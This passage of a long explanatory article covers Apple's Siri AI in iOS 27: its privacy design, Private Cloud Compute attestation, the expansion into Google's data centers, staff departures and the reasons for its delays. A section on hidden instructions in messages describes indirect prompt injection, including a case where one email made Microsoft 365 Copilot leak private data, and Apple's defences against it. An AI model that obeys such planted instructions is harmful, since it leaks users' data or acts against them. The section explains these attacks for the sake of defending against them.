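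Customers can also turn on a setting that lets Apple store recordings, transcripts and Siri's replies, according to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 26, 2026. Reviewers may read some of them and see related details, such as the names of the user's contacts. Apple may also fine-tune Siri's models on these transcripts. That is compatible with its promise about foundation models only if "Siri models" means something else, and Apple doesn't explain the distinction in the terms.

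### Tracing a request for a hotel confirmation number

When Apple announced Siri AI in June, one of its examples was finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Software on the phone called the system orchestrator coordinates such a request. It uses the Spotlight index, a searchable catalog of what is in the user's apps, and the App Toolbox. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* says the App Toolbox identifies the app tools that might help.

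Apple has described these parts without publishing the full sequence, so the order below is partly inference:

1. The user asks, "What's my confirmation number for the hotel in Lisbon?"
2. The orchestrator searches the Spotlight index. The index is "semantic", meaning that it matches by meaning as well as by exact words, so it can find an email titled "Your reservation" even if the word "hotel" never appears.
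3. If the user had said "this hotel" while looking at a web page, the orchestrator would also need the content of the screen.
4. If the user had asked Siri to save the number in a note, the App Toolbox would find a suitable action in the Notes app. A simple question doesn't need one.
5. The orchestrator passes the question and the relevant text to a model, either on the phone or on a server.
6. The model picks out the number, and Siri gives it to the user.

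Apple says the index and the App Toolbox work entirely on the device, but items that Siri finds with the index can still leave the phone. If a server model has to read an email, the phone must send the relevant text. In its privacy terms of September 14, 2026, Apple says that Apple Intelligence is designed to identify the data a model needs, which implies that the phone sends a few passages rather than the whole mailbox.

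Apple has not said which model would handle the hotel question. A model on the phone could probably copy a number from a short email, but comparing four bookings and drafting an itinerary would more likely need a server.

### What leaves the phone

Apple's privacy promises depend on where the data goes. The table draws on Apple's June announcement and several of its privacy documents, including *Search & Privacy*, dated October 26, 2026.

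| What happens | What leaves the phone | What Apple says about it |
|---|---|---|
| A model on the phone answers | No request to a server model | The task can finish without data leaving the device |
| Private Cloud Compute answers | The request and the personal data it needs | The servers delete it after replying, and Apple can't read it |
| Apple measures how the servers are used | Approximate size of the request and reply, features used, time taken | Apple may collect this, without the content and without linking it to the user |
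| Siri looks something up on the web | The request, or part of it | Apple may store it and use it to improve search |
| The Siri app syncs conversations | The conversation history | iCloud syncs it "privately" between the user's devices |
| The user turns on Improve Siri and Dictation | Recordings, transcripts and replies | Apple may keep them for up to two years, and reviewed samples for longer |
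| The user looks up a picture with Google | The picture | Google's privacy policy applies, but Google does not see the user's IP address |

Web searches are the exception users are most likely to overlook. In a demonstration reported in Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026), Rockwell asked Siri what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch, and it gathered the answer from his text messages. When he then asked which drinks would go with the food, Siri used Apple's World Knowledge service, which finds information from outside the phone.

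The hotel request could also lead to a search. If the user then asked, "What time does its restaurant open?", Siri would presumably have to search for the hotel by name, which may have come from a private email. Apple says it does not link such searches to the user's account. But a search can itself reveal personal information, and Apple may keep it, whereas Private Cloud Compute would have deleted it.

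Users can turn on a log called the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report under Privacy & Security in the phone's settings. It lists the requests the phone sent to Private Cloud Compute and those sent through Siri to outside services such as ChatGPT.

### How Private Cloud Compute works

Services such as iMessage can hide messages from their operator because the server only has to pass them on. A model running on a server has to read an email to find a confirmation number in it, so Private Cloud Compute has to decrypt the request. Apple designed its servers so that they can't keep the data or show it to anyone, and the phone checks that it is talking to such a server before sending anything.

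The check is called attestation, which means cryptographic proof of which software a server is running. It works like this:

1. Apple publishes a fingerprint of each version of the server software in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry from the log without outsiders being able to detect it.
2. Each server proves to the phone which software it is running.
3. The phone compares that software's fingerprint with the log.
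4. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can open it. If they don't, it sends nothing.

If an administrator secretly installed a version that saved people's emails, its fingerprint would not be in the log, and phones would not use that server. Apple could still publish a bad version, but it would have to list that version in the public log.

The approved software also restricts what Apple's own staff can do. Administrators of ordinary servers can usually log in remotely to fix a fault, and may see or copy customers' data while doing so. Apple left remote login and interactive debugging out of Private Cloud Compute. The servers have no general-purpose log and can report only measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. Whenever a server restarts, it discards the encryption keys for its storage and makes new random ones, so any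 data left there become unreadable.

Apple also tries to stop attackers from singling out one person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address. Each request carries a single-use credential instead of the user's identity, and the phone encrypts it so that only a small group of servers can decrypt it.

As an illustration, suppose there were 1,000 servers and each phone chose 10 at random for every request. An attacker who controlled one server could decrypt about 1 percent of requests. For someone who made 100 requests, the chance that at least one of them was among those would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. So the design would not keep a frequent user entirely safe from a compromised server. What it does is limit the attacker to scattered requests from people the attacker can't choose. (Apple has not published the real numbers.)

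### Who can check Apple's claims?

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software has flaws. Apple relies partly on outside researchers to find them. It promised to publish every version of the server software within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the relevant update came out first. In October 2024 it released tools that let researchers run the software on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also offers rewards to people who find ways for data to leak, for outsiders to break in, or for someone with internal access to compromise the system.

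Apple's servers also undergo formal audits. The latest report, Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), carries the letterhead of the accounting firm Ernst & Young and covers the year to April 30, 2026. Apple says these reports cover how it sets up its servers, keeps verifying them and protects the information inside. The period ended before Apple announced it was expanding into Google's data centers, so the report is not evidence about the servers there.

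Independent specialists have mostly welcomed the openness but pointed out its limits. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called the system a "bold step forward, not without flaws". The security firm based this assessment only on Apple's own description in the original announcement, before anyone could inspect the software. Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, said in Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* that most consumers can't inspect code, but that publishing it at least helps others test Apple's claims. The protection therefore depends on qualified people continuing to inspect the code.

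### The move into Google's cloud

Cloud Pro, the most capable of the AFM 3 models, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published on June 8, says the company's requirements have not changed, only how it meets them. Apple also kept its own servers, and InfoQ (2026) described the arrangement as "an expansion, not a migration".

Nvidia Confidential Computing is the main technology that protects data on the Nvidia chips. According to Nvidia, it isolates a task inside a protected area of the hardware, encrypts data as they move between components, and lets other software verify the system before sending it anything sensitive. On the main processors, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) similarly isolate a virtual machine (a software-based computer running inside a physical one) from the rest of the system. A Google security chip called Titan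 checks that the server has started up properly.

Apple does not rely on these technologies alone. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that at a conference in June, Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, ranked cloud AI systems on a scale from 0 to 3. Ordinary services, which rely largely on policy for protection, are at level 0. Level 3 requires defenses against tampering with hardware before it is installed and against side-channel attacks, in which attackers work out secrets from indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes.

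For the Google servers, Apple says those defenses include:

- a permanent record of every piece of Google hardware in the system, which makes it harder to slip in a doctored machine;
- proof from at least two companies' security hardware for any component that could leak data, so that an attacker would have to defeat both;
- a separate virtual machine for the keys, away from the software that handles incoming requests;
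- attestation of the software underneath the virtual machines as well as inside them.

Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) added in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple had made that underlying software open source so that others could inspect it. Apple still decides which software its phones will trust.

Even so, users have to trust more companies than before. Apple designed the chips in its original servers and controlled the buildings. With Cloud Pro, users also depend on Nvidia, Intel and Google to make secure hardware, and on Google to guard the machines. This doesn't give Google permission to read the requests, but a serious flaw in another company's chip could now expose data that Apple has promised to protect.

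The protections were also incomplete at first. Apple said in June that it would be "gradually ramping" toward the full set during a summer preview, and promised an updated security guide later in the year. In July, InfoQ still described the system as a preview and noted that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it used.

The security blog flyingpenguin was much harsher in *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, complaining that Apple had repeated "the identical privacy promise" after moving its best model off its own hardware. It also objected that Apple's builds are not reproducible, meaning that outsiders can't compile the published source code and get exactly the software that the servers run. The blog noted that Trail of Bits had found the same gap in a similar system at WhatsApp, along with eight serious flaws that could let a server pass attestation when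 it should not.

The point about builds is correct but limited, because Apple promises to publish the finished software for the Google servers, and attestation is meant to prove that the servers are running it. Researchers can therefore examine the right program, but finished software is much harder to read than source code, and they can't be sure that the source code Apple releases matches it. The WhatsApp findings show that a company can use this kind of technology and still get the attestation wrong. They don't show that Apple made the same mistakes, but they are a good reason to want outside tests of Apple's version.

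In response to such doubts, Apple said it would publish all the software, supply research tools and let researchers work on live servers through its bounty program. *Scientific American* wrote in June that, until Apple opened the Google arrangement to inspection, its security would rest "largely on the company’s word". Apple did not immediately respond to the magazine's request for comment.

### Instructions hidden in messages

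All of these measures protect data from people who should not have access, but they do not stop the assistant from misusing its own access. To find the hotel number, Siri may read emails from strangers, and a language model receives their text together with the user's request. The model cannot always distinguish the user's instructions from text it is only meant to read. A stranger can exploit this by putting instructions for the assistant in an email, an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

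Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the most dangerous combination of features: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The personalized Siri has all three. The old Siri could set a timer or send a dictated message without a language model first reading the user's inbox, so this danger comes with the abilities Apple promised in 2024.

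In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak private data when the recipient later asked it about something unrelated. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it, according to *Scientific American*. Apple has also strengthened its safeguards after researchers got past them, according to 9to5Mac's *Researchers detail how a prompt injection attack bypassed Apple Intelligence protections*.

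In *Secure your app*, a session for app developers at Apple's June 2026 conference, Apple engineers called prompt injection "an active research area" and talked about reducing the risk, not eliminating it. They distinguished between two kinds of harm. An attacker might change the details of an action, so that a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker, or change the action itself, so that a request to summarize an email ends with the assistant opening a malicious web page.

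The engineers recommended some defenses that change the model's input. Developers can remove sensitive details from it, so the model can't leak them, and can mark outside text as untrusted. Marking text this way, known as spotlighting, helps only if the model treats the marked text as untrusted, and a cleverly written message may cause it not to.

Apple prefers to start with defenses that don't depend on the model's judgment. When Siri chooses an action in an app, separate software first estimates the risk, based on the circumstances and what the action can do, such as deleting photos or sending data elsewhere. If the risk is high, the action runs only if the user approves it. Some actions also require the user to unlock the phone first. App developers can make the unlocking rule stricter for their own apps but can't weaken Apple's minimum for its standard actions.

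The circumstances matter because even a harmless-looking action can be useful to an attacker. Apple's example was setting a timer with a text label. The timer does no damage, but hidden instructions could make Siri write more instructions into the label, which Siri would read when the user later asks it to list the timers.

Asking users to confirm an action works best when they didn't expect the action. Someone who has only asked for a hotel number will probably refuse if Siri asks for permission to forward ten emails. Confirmation works less well for someone who has asked Siri to send the number to a friend, because that person expects a request for permission. If an attacker has changed the recipient, the user has to notice the wrong name. Asking more often would not necessarily help, since people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading.

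Willison suspected that this problem caused the first postponement. *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (Willison, 2025), published the day after Apple announced it, describes "a hunch that this delay might relate to security". Apple has never confirmed this, and none of the faults that Gurman listed in February 2026 involved hidden instructions. Whether or not security work delayed the release, Apple's engineers said they had used some of these defenses in designing Siri AI.

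## Did staff losses or a change of design cause the delay?

Apple's executives said the new Siri took so long because its first design wasn't good enough and they had to replace it. Readers could easily have blamed staff losses instead, because on January 30, 2026, twelve days before Gurman wrote about the testing problems, Bloomberg's *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* described a run of departures from Apple's AI teams.

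Neither staff losses nor a change of design is a very good explanation for the delay reported in February 2026. Most of the known departures have little obvious connection to the faults, and Apple changed the design before Bloomberg first reported the March 2026 target.

### Who left, and where they went

The four researchers Bloomberg named were Yinfei Yang, Haoxuan You, Bailin Wang and Zirui Wang. All four had worked on the Foundation Models team, which develops the AFM models behind Apple Intelligence, according to the full text published by The Star as *Apple loses more AI researchers and a Siri executive in latest departures*. Bloomberg did not say which models or features each had worked on.

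The executive was Stuart Bowers, one of the most senior people working on Siri. He had helped lead Apple's failed self-driving car project before he became one of the managers responsible for turning Siri around. In 2025 Apple gave him a larger role, working on how Siri determines its responses.

The Foundation Models team had already lost its head, Ruoming Pang, to Meta in July 2025. Pang had joined Apple from Google's parent company in 2021 and ran a team of roughly 100 people. Gurman's *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree* (2025) reported that Meta offered a pay package worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Tom Gunter, one of Pang's top deputies, had left the month before, and several engineers were telling colleagues they planned to leave too. Zhifeng Chen took over the team. People close to the team named Zirui Wang as one of four possible managers under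 Chen, so Wang, who left six months later, was probably fairly senior.

Ke Yang's work was more closely tied to Siri. He led the Answers, Knowledge and Information team, which was developing a way for Siri to answer questions with information from the web. Bloomberg's *Apple’s Head of ChatGPT-Like AI Search Effort to Leave for Meta* (2025) reported that he was leaving only a few weeks after he took the job.

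| Person | Work at Apple | Destination | Date of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoming Pang | Head of the Foundation Models team | Meta's superintelligence team | July 7, 2025 |
| Ke Yang | Head of the team building web answers for Siri | Meta | October 15, 2025 |
| Yinfei Yang | Foundation Models researcher | A new company of Yang's own | January 30, 2026 |
| Haoxuan You | Foundation Models researcher | Meta's superintelligence research arm | January 30, 2026 |
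| Bailin Wang | Foundation Models researcher | Meta, to work on recommendations | January 30, 2026 |
| Zirui Wang | Foundation Models researcher | Google DeepMind | January 30, 2026 |
| Stuart Bowers | Siri executive working on how the assistant responds | Google DeepMind | January 30, 2026 |

In the January article, Bloomberg counted "well over a dozen" AI researchers who had left Apple in the previous six months. Pang's exit became public about three weeks before that period began, so the total may not include it.

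Two of the seven went to Google DeepMind, which was helping Apple build the models for the new Siri. They may still have been contributing to Apple's products, although Bloomberg did not report that either would work on the Apple project.

### The new management

Apple changed Siri's leadership even more thoroughly than the team that built it. John Giannandrea, who joined Apple in 2018, ran its AI work when the company announced the personalized Siri in 2024. In a June 2026 newsletter, Gurman traced his removal to a meeting of executives in early 2025. Jeff Williams, then chief operating officer, led the meeting, and Cook did not attend, according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s how Apple’s internal AI pivot happened, per Bloomberg*.

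The executives agreed that Apple Intelligence was in crisis. Giannandrea attended the meeting, but Cook had already lost confidence in him, according to a summary of the newsletter on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Mike Rockwell, who had led the Vision Pro project, volunteered to take over. Years earlier, Apple's former hardware chief, Dan Riccio, had asked Rockwell to draw up a five-year plan for rebuilding Siri, but Apple's leaders had not acted on it.

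Rockwell then argued with Federighi about who his boss would be. He wanted to remove Giannandrea entirely and report straight to Cook, while Federighi wanted Siri to stay within software engineering, according to iPhone in Canada (2026). Rockwell thought Federighi did not appreciate how important AI was and considered withdrawing from the Siri project, but eventually accepted the job under Federighi.

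Cook approved Rockwell's appointment in March 2025, the same month Apple announced the first postponement. Apple had therefore built the postponed version largely under the previous management, while the problems reported in February 2026 came almost a year after the change.

Giannandrea kept charge of Apple's AI research and models until December 1, 2025. That day, Apple (2025) announced that he was stepping down and would advise the company until he retired in the spring. Apple presented this as a retirement and thanked him, whereas Bloomberg wrote that Cook had "relieved" him of his duties.

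Apple hired Amar Subramanya as vice president of AI, reporting to Federighi. Subramanya had spent 16 years at Google, where he became head of engineering for the Gemini assistant, and then worked briefly at Microsoft. He took charge of the foundation models, machine learning research, and AI safety and evaluation. The rest of Giannandrea's organization went to Sabih Khan, the new chief operating officer, and Eddy Cue, the head of services. Federighi now controlled both Siri and the models it relied on, which had been in separate parts of the company since March.

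Daphne Luong, the manager between Pang and Giannandrea, also lost her operational role at the end of 2025. The head of the Foundation Models team and both levels of management above had therefore changed within about six months. Subramanya had been at Apple for only ten weeks when Gurman reported the testing problems, so he could hardly have caused them.

The change of chief executive came too late to affect the delay. Apple (2026) announced in April that John Ternus, its head of hardware engineering, would succeed Cook on September 1 and that Cook would become executive chairman. Siri AI came out 13 days after Ternus took over. According to *Apple’s new CEO cuts managers and budgets, Bloomberg reports* (Constantin, 2026), Ternus was cutting managers and budgets by the end of September to get products out faster.

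Siri's staff were still unsettled after the release. In November, Apple laid off employees who worked on the assistant's older infrastructure but spared those working on its newer AI systems, according to MacRumors' *Gurman* (2026). Gurman wrote that month that Rockwell "continues to seriously consider stepping down" and might leave Apple altogether in 2027. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Boss May Leave* (2026) relayed Gurman's view that losing Rockwell would be a major blow.

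### Could the departures have caused the faults?

The new Siri was already far too slow in late 2025. Bloomberg placed the four researchers' exits in the "recent weeks" before January 30, so they probably left too late to have caused this. Pang, Gunter and Ke Yang left earlier, so their absence could have done harm.

Siri depends on both the language models and the software around them, and most of the people who left had worked on the models. A weak model could give inaccurate answers or struggle with complex requests, and a slow one would delay every response. But Apple was by then building Google's technology into its models, so it depended less on its own researchers for that part of Siri. The bug that cut off fast speakers has no obvious connection with the work of those who left.

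Of the departures from Siri itself, Bowers's is the most likely to have contributed to the delay. He worked on how Siri decides what to do with a request, and at least two of the reported faults, the misprocessed requests and the needless hand-offs to ChatGPT, were roughly in that area. But if he left at about the same time as the researchers, his teams had built most of the software under test while he was still there. His departure could then have slowed the repairs, but it would not explain what caused the faults.

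In February, web search was one of the two features that Gurman thought might still arrive in iOS 26.4, even though the team working on it had lost its leader, Ke Yang. If losing a leader made a feature late, web search should have been among the worst affected. This counts only slightly against the staffing explanation, because Yang had led the team for just a few weeks, and a team can more easily do without a new leader than one who has led it for years.

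Siri's engineering team also gained people. According to GMX, Federighi told a staff meeting in August 2025 that Rockwell and the Vision Pro software group, who had moved to Siri, had sped up the work. A count of departures leaves out these transfers. Engineers who know headsets still have to learn how Siri works, but their arrival makes it harder to argue that Apple simply had too few people on the project.

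Gurman's February article did not mention the departures. Bloomberg had reported them less than two weeks before, so he had good reason to mention them if his sources had linked them to the delay. He wrote instead that the new Siri had "been a complex undertaking". The omission doesn't prove that the departures were harmless, because people testing software see what goes wrong but may not know which departed colleague could have fixed it.

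### Did the outsourcing drive people out?

Siri's troubles may also have led researchers to leave, by prompting Apple to look for outside help. Bloomberg wrote in the January article that many of the exits stemmed from Apple's decision to outsource some of its AI technology, and that the decision to use Google had "rankled staff".

The order of events supports this. By early summer 2025, Siri's new managers were considering outside models, and the discussions had hurt morale on the Foundation Models team, according to Gurman. When Pang left in July, Apple was still developing a version of Siri on the team's own models, but its researchers knew their work might not be used in the company's most important AI product. Bloomberg reported the latest exits 18 days after Apple and Google confirmed their agreement.

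Money is another possible explanation for the departures. Meta was offering top AI engineers many millions of dollars a year, far more than Apple paid for similar work, and it also hired from OpenAI and Anthropic. Pang might have accepted such an offer even if Apple had never considered an outside model. But three of the seven people in the table did not go to Meta, so Meta's offers can't explain all of the departures.

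A company that loses its best model builders has more reason to buy a model, and buying one gives the remaining builders another reason to leave. If that happened at Apple, the departures could have contributed indirectly to the delay by making the company more dependent on Google and forcing it to fit new models into software it had developed with its own models. No one has reported that this is why Apple chose Google, and the companies' joint statement gave a different reason.

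### The case that such turnover is normal

AppleInsider argued that the departures mattered little, because Apple had "about Silicon Valley-average churn" in its AI program and the exits did not "point to disruption inside the company's Siri roadmap". It argued that Meta and Google were recruiting aggressively everywhere, and that Apple had long accepted that some researchers would leave because it cares more about finished products than open-ended research. It said rivals could outbid Apple for individuals but could not copy its control of the iPhone's hardware and software.

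The site gave no figure for the average or for Apple. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the details. Suppose that 15 researchers left in six months and that all of them came from a team of 100. That would be 15 percent in half a year. If the rate continued for another six months, the team would lose about 28 percent of its original members over the year, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72. But Bloomberg's count covered AI researchers across Apple. If the 15 came from a group of 300, the annual figure would be just under 10 percent. (Both the 15 and the 300 are illustrations, and neither calculation allows for new hires.)

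Even a normal rate of turnover can hurt a particular project. A team leader's departure counts the same as a recent hire's in that rate, and Apple had lost several leaders. AppleInsider's argument is stronger against the claim that Apple's AI program was collapsing than against the narrower claim that losing Bowers or Pang delayed Siri somewhat.

AppleInsider also described Apple's approach to Siri as "steady, incremental progress rather than rapid overhauls", which would make the project less vulnerable to people leaving. But Apple executives said, both before and after that article, that they had given up on an incremental version and reworked the whole assistant.

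### Apple's own explanation

Rockwell discussed the delay in June 2026, at the technical talk for journalists where Subramanya explained the new models. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, he said that in 2025 Apple had built a first version that was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri" and added tool calling, which lets a language model choose and run functions such as a search or an app action. "We had it working," he said, but it did not deliver the experience Apple wanted.

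Apple also had a design that needed much more extensive changes, and chose that instead. Rockwell said the team "literally, tore it to the ground, rebuilt it from the ground up" on the new models. He said this made possible, among other things, a Siri app and the same assistant on every Apple device.

Federighi had given a similar account a year earlier, in the June 2025 interview he and Joswiak gave to Tom's Guide and TechRadar. He described two versions of Siri's architecture, which he called V1 and V2. Apple had V1 working shortly before its June 2024 conference and used it for the demonstrations there. Apple then spent months extending V1 to more app actions and improving its searches.

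Apple already knew it would eventually want V2, which Federighi called "a deeper end-to-end architecture", according to TechRadar's *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2025). In the spring of 2025, Apple concluded that further work would never make V1 good enough, so it announced the delay and moved to V2.

That August, Federighi told Apple's staff that the problem with the first version was its "hybrid architecture", which combined Siri's existing system with large language models, according to iClarified. In such a design, the old system might set timers and a language model might answer questions about emails. A request like "Set a timer for the pasta recipe Jamie sent me" would need both, because Siri has to find the cooking time in a message before it can set the timer. One system would have to pass the request to the other without losing any of it. An end-to-end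 design uses one system for the whole request.

| Account | The first version | Its replacement | How much Apple reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federighi to journalists, June 2025 | V1, working by June 2024 | V2, one architecture across all of Siri | A lot: V1 was "sort of half" of V2 |
| Federighi to staff, August 2025 | A hybrid of the old Siri and large language models | An "end-to-end revamp" | Not stated |
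| Rockwell to journalists, June 2026 | An incremental version with tool calling, working in 2025 | A Siri rebuilt "from the ground up" | Nothing, if taken literally |

In all three accounts, Apple had a working first version, found it inadequate and replaced it with a more unified design. The accounts differ on how much of the first version survived. When TechRadar asked Federighi whether the second version was a wholesale rebuild, he said it was not a fresh start and that Apple was "very much building up upon" its work for the first. Rockwell said a year later that Apple had torn Siri to the ground, and he stressed the word "literally".

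Rockwell and Federighi may have been talking about different things. Rockwell said that Apple tore down Siri, which could mean the old assistant from 2011, while Federighi was discussing the newer V1 software that Apple had added to it. Apple could have thrown out the old command system and kept much of V1. The two men may also have presented the same work differently. In 2025 Federighi had to reassure people that a year's work had not been wasted, and in 2026 Rockwell was introducing a product that Apple wanted to look new. Apple may also have decided on a more radical rebuild some time after June 2025.

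In The Wall Street Journal's *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More* (2025), Joswiak told the columnist Joanna Stern that releasing something with "an error rate that we felt was unacceptable" would have been more disappointing than the delay. Federighi told her that Apple had wanted Siri to be "really, really reliable" and could not achieve that in the time it had expected.

TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026) questioned whether this explanation was satisfying, since a company with Apple's talent could be expected to know what a true AI assistant would require. By Federighi's account, Apple did know this and was working on V2 before it announced anything, but it believed V1 would be good enough to release first. Apple's mistake was trusting a temporary design too much and advertising features that depended on it.

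### Which of the two delays does it explain?

Apple's account closely fits the first postponement. In early 2025 the company moved the personalized Siri from iOS 18.4 to iOS 18.5, and its engineers were "racing to fix a rash of bugs", according to Bloomberg reporting cited by 9to5Mac. Federighi and other executives had strong concerns that the features did not work properly or as advertised, and some people on the AI team thought Apple might have to scrap them. Bugs and doubts like these might arise when a design has reached its limits.

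The change of design explains the delay reported in February 2026 less well, because Apple had already moved to V2. Federighi said in early June 2025 that Apple had switched that spring, and Bloomberg reported the iOS 26.4 target on June 12. Apple therefore knew about the rebuilding when it was aiming for March 2026, and should have allowed time for it. The change accounts for most of the wait between spring 2025 and spring 2026, but something else must have gone wrong for Apple to miss the later date.

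Apple may have underestimated how hard V2 would be to finish. Federighi said in June 2025 that V2 was working inside the company but was not yet good enough. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi shares encouraging update on Siri progress at all-hands meeting* reported that he told staff in August that the revamp "has given us the results we needed". Bloomberg had likened that meeting to an hourlong pep talk, so he may have overstated the progress. Testers were still finding faults in February. Apple had replaced V1 because it was unreliable, and now had the same complaint about V2. That suggests that V1's design was only part of the reason the assistant was so hard to finish.

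Rockwell's explanation would cover both delays if his unsatisfactory "first version" was the software that employees were testing in February, but it probably wasn't. He said Apple built the first version on top of the original Siri and had it working in 2025. Gurman wrote that the February software was on an "entirely new architecture", and Bloomberg reported in January that both Siri versions then in development used a new architecture with models from Google's team. These descriptions could refer to the same software only if Bloomberg used "architecture" loosely, to mean new models inside a largely old assistant. That is unlikely, but Gurman said so little about Linwood that it remains possible.

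A change of models fits the dates better than the change from V1 to V2. In July 2025 Apple had still not chosen between its own models and outside ones, and in November its deal with Google was close but not final. So Apple probably chose the models after it had settled on the target, and may have had only a few months to make them work with the rest of Siri. Models can differ in how they format tool calls, how fast they respond and what mistakes they make, so engineers who switch models have to adjust and retest the software around them. Neither Apple nor Bloomberg has blamed the faults on the move to Google's technology, so this explanation is an inference. The new models may equally have fixed more problems than they caused.

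Apple may also have decided after February to release everything with the app and the more powerful models planned for iOS 27, instead of repairing the personalized Siri for iOS 26.5. Federighi has denied that Apple changed its aims. In June 2026 he described Siri as "an integral but conversational tool" and not a separate chatbot, according to Tom's Guide (2026), even though it now had its own app. A decision to wait would help explain why iOS 26.5 contained none of the new features, even those that had seemed closest to ready. It would not explain the faults, which Gurman's sources had described while Apple was still trying to get the features into iOS 26.

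## Did the 2026 launch hold?

Apple kept its promise to release the new Siri in 2026. It left the new features out of both spring updates and released them together in iOS 27 on September 14, whereas Gurman had reported in February that Apple was working to spread them over several updates. iOS 27 also included chatbot features that Gurman had described as a separate project.

### Two spring updates without the new Siri

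Apple released the first beta of iOS 26.4 in the week after Gurman's report, about a week earlier than his newsletter had suggested. It had no new Siri features. MacRumors still thought a spring release was possible, because Apple could add them in a later beta and its executives were reportedly reluctant to delay them past spring.

Apple released the finished version on Tuesday, March 24. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the main addition was Playlist Playground, which uses AI to make a music playlist from a written description, and that people waiting for a better Siri would "have to keep waiting".

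According to the newspaper's list of new features, that release included neither of the two features that Gurman had thought might still arrive in March, web search and custom image generation. Apple's whiteboard app, Freeform, gained tools for making and editing images, but they were not part of Siri.

Six days later, on March 30, Apple gave developers the first beta of iOS 26.5. Employees had reportedly found all the promised abilities in their internal version of that update, but MacRumors' *New Siri Features Absent From iOS 26.5 Beta* (2026) found no sign of them in the version for developers. Either Apple took them out before sharing the update, or it had been testing them in a separate internal version. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26.5 beta arrives with no Gemini-powered AI features* (2026) noted that Apple could still release another iOS 26 update over the summer if the features were ready, but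 Apple held them for iOS 27.

The finished iOS 26.5 came out on May 11. Cassinelli (2026), in *Hey Siri, open Software Update*, gives the date as "Monday, May 12", but that Monday was the 11th. Apple's *Archive* page of press releases also dates the start of the rollout of encrypted RCS messaging, one of the update's main features, to May 11. RCS is a text-messaging standard that both iPhones and Android phones use. Other one-day differences in this story come from time zones. For example, Apple's *Archive* page for Singapore dates the Siri AI announcement June 9, when it was still June 8 in California.

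Cassinelli's list of new features in iOS 26.5 includes place suggestions in Maps, a wallpaper and a way to snooze reminders. Gurman had described a notice in internal versions of the update that mentioned "Siri enhancements", but nothing on Cassinelli's list matches them.

### When Apple gave up on the spring

In late March, the week before the iOS 26.5 beta, Gurman reported that iOS 27 would contain both a standalone Siri chatbot app and all the Siri features Apple had announced in 2024, according to MacRumors. If his February and March reports both described Apple's plans at the time, Apple gave up on the intermediate releases within about six weeks.

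The reason is less clear. 9to5Mac suggested that Apple might want more time, but it was guessing from the missing features rather than reporting what a source had said. Unfixed faults would be enough to explain the decision.

As Gruber had argued in February, the timing also gave Apple a reason to wait. Apple released iOS 26.5 four weeks before its June conference, so a personalized Siri in that update would have been Apple's newest assistant for only a month.

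### What arrived in iOS 27

Developers could try Siri AI on the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro from June 8, the day Apple announced it. The public beta followed in July, and Apple announced on September 14 that Siri AI "is here". The table shows when users received each Siri improvement that Apple announced in June 2024.

| Promised in June 2024 | When users got it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
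| Typed requests, better handling of stumbles, help with Apple products | October 28, 2024, in iOS 18.1 | Improves the existing Siri |
| Link to ChatGPT | By March 2025 | Lets Siri pass some requests to ChatGPT |
| Personal context | September 14, 2026, in iOS 27 | Finds information in messages, emails, photos and some other companies' apps |
| Onscreen awareness | September 14, 2026, in iOS 27 | Answers questions about what is on the screen, such as a text about a potluck |
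| Actions in and across apps | September 14, 2026, in iOS 27 | Carries out tasks such as drafting an email, or editing and sharing a set of photos |

All three postponed abilities therefore arrived on the same day, almost six months after iOS 26.4 and 27 months after Apple first showed them.

It is harder to tell how fully Apple delivered the app actions. In 2024 it promised hundreds of new ones, but in its June 2026 announcement it mentioned "even more systemwide app actions" without giving a number. For personal context, Siri can search other companies' apps only if their developers connect them to Spotlight.

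iOS 27 also brought the separate Siri app, which keeps past conversations, and answers drawn from the web. Under the schedule that Gurman reported in January, people would have used the personalized Siri for about six months before getting a chatbot. In the event there was no period in which users had one without the other.

### Devices and languages

Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, and on any model from the iPhone 16 onward. It also runs on the Vision Pro, on Macs and iPads with an M1 chip or later, and on the iPad mini with an A17 Pro chip. Recent Apple Watches can use it when a compatible iPhone is nearby.

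People who bought an iPhone 16 in 2024 for the new Siri did not have to buy another phone to get it, but they do not get the more expressive voices or the improved dictation, which need newer hardware.

At first, Siri AI worked only in English. Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish with iOS 27.2 on October 26. That met the October target that Lilian Rincon, its vice president of AI product marketing, had announced on September 9, according to 9to5Mac. Washenko (2026) reported in *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates* that Apple also updated all its other platforms that day.

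Apple Intelligence supported 16 languages in June, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. After the October update, Siri AI was still unavailable in ten of them, including German, Italian and both forms of Chinese.

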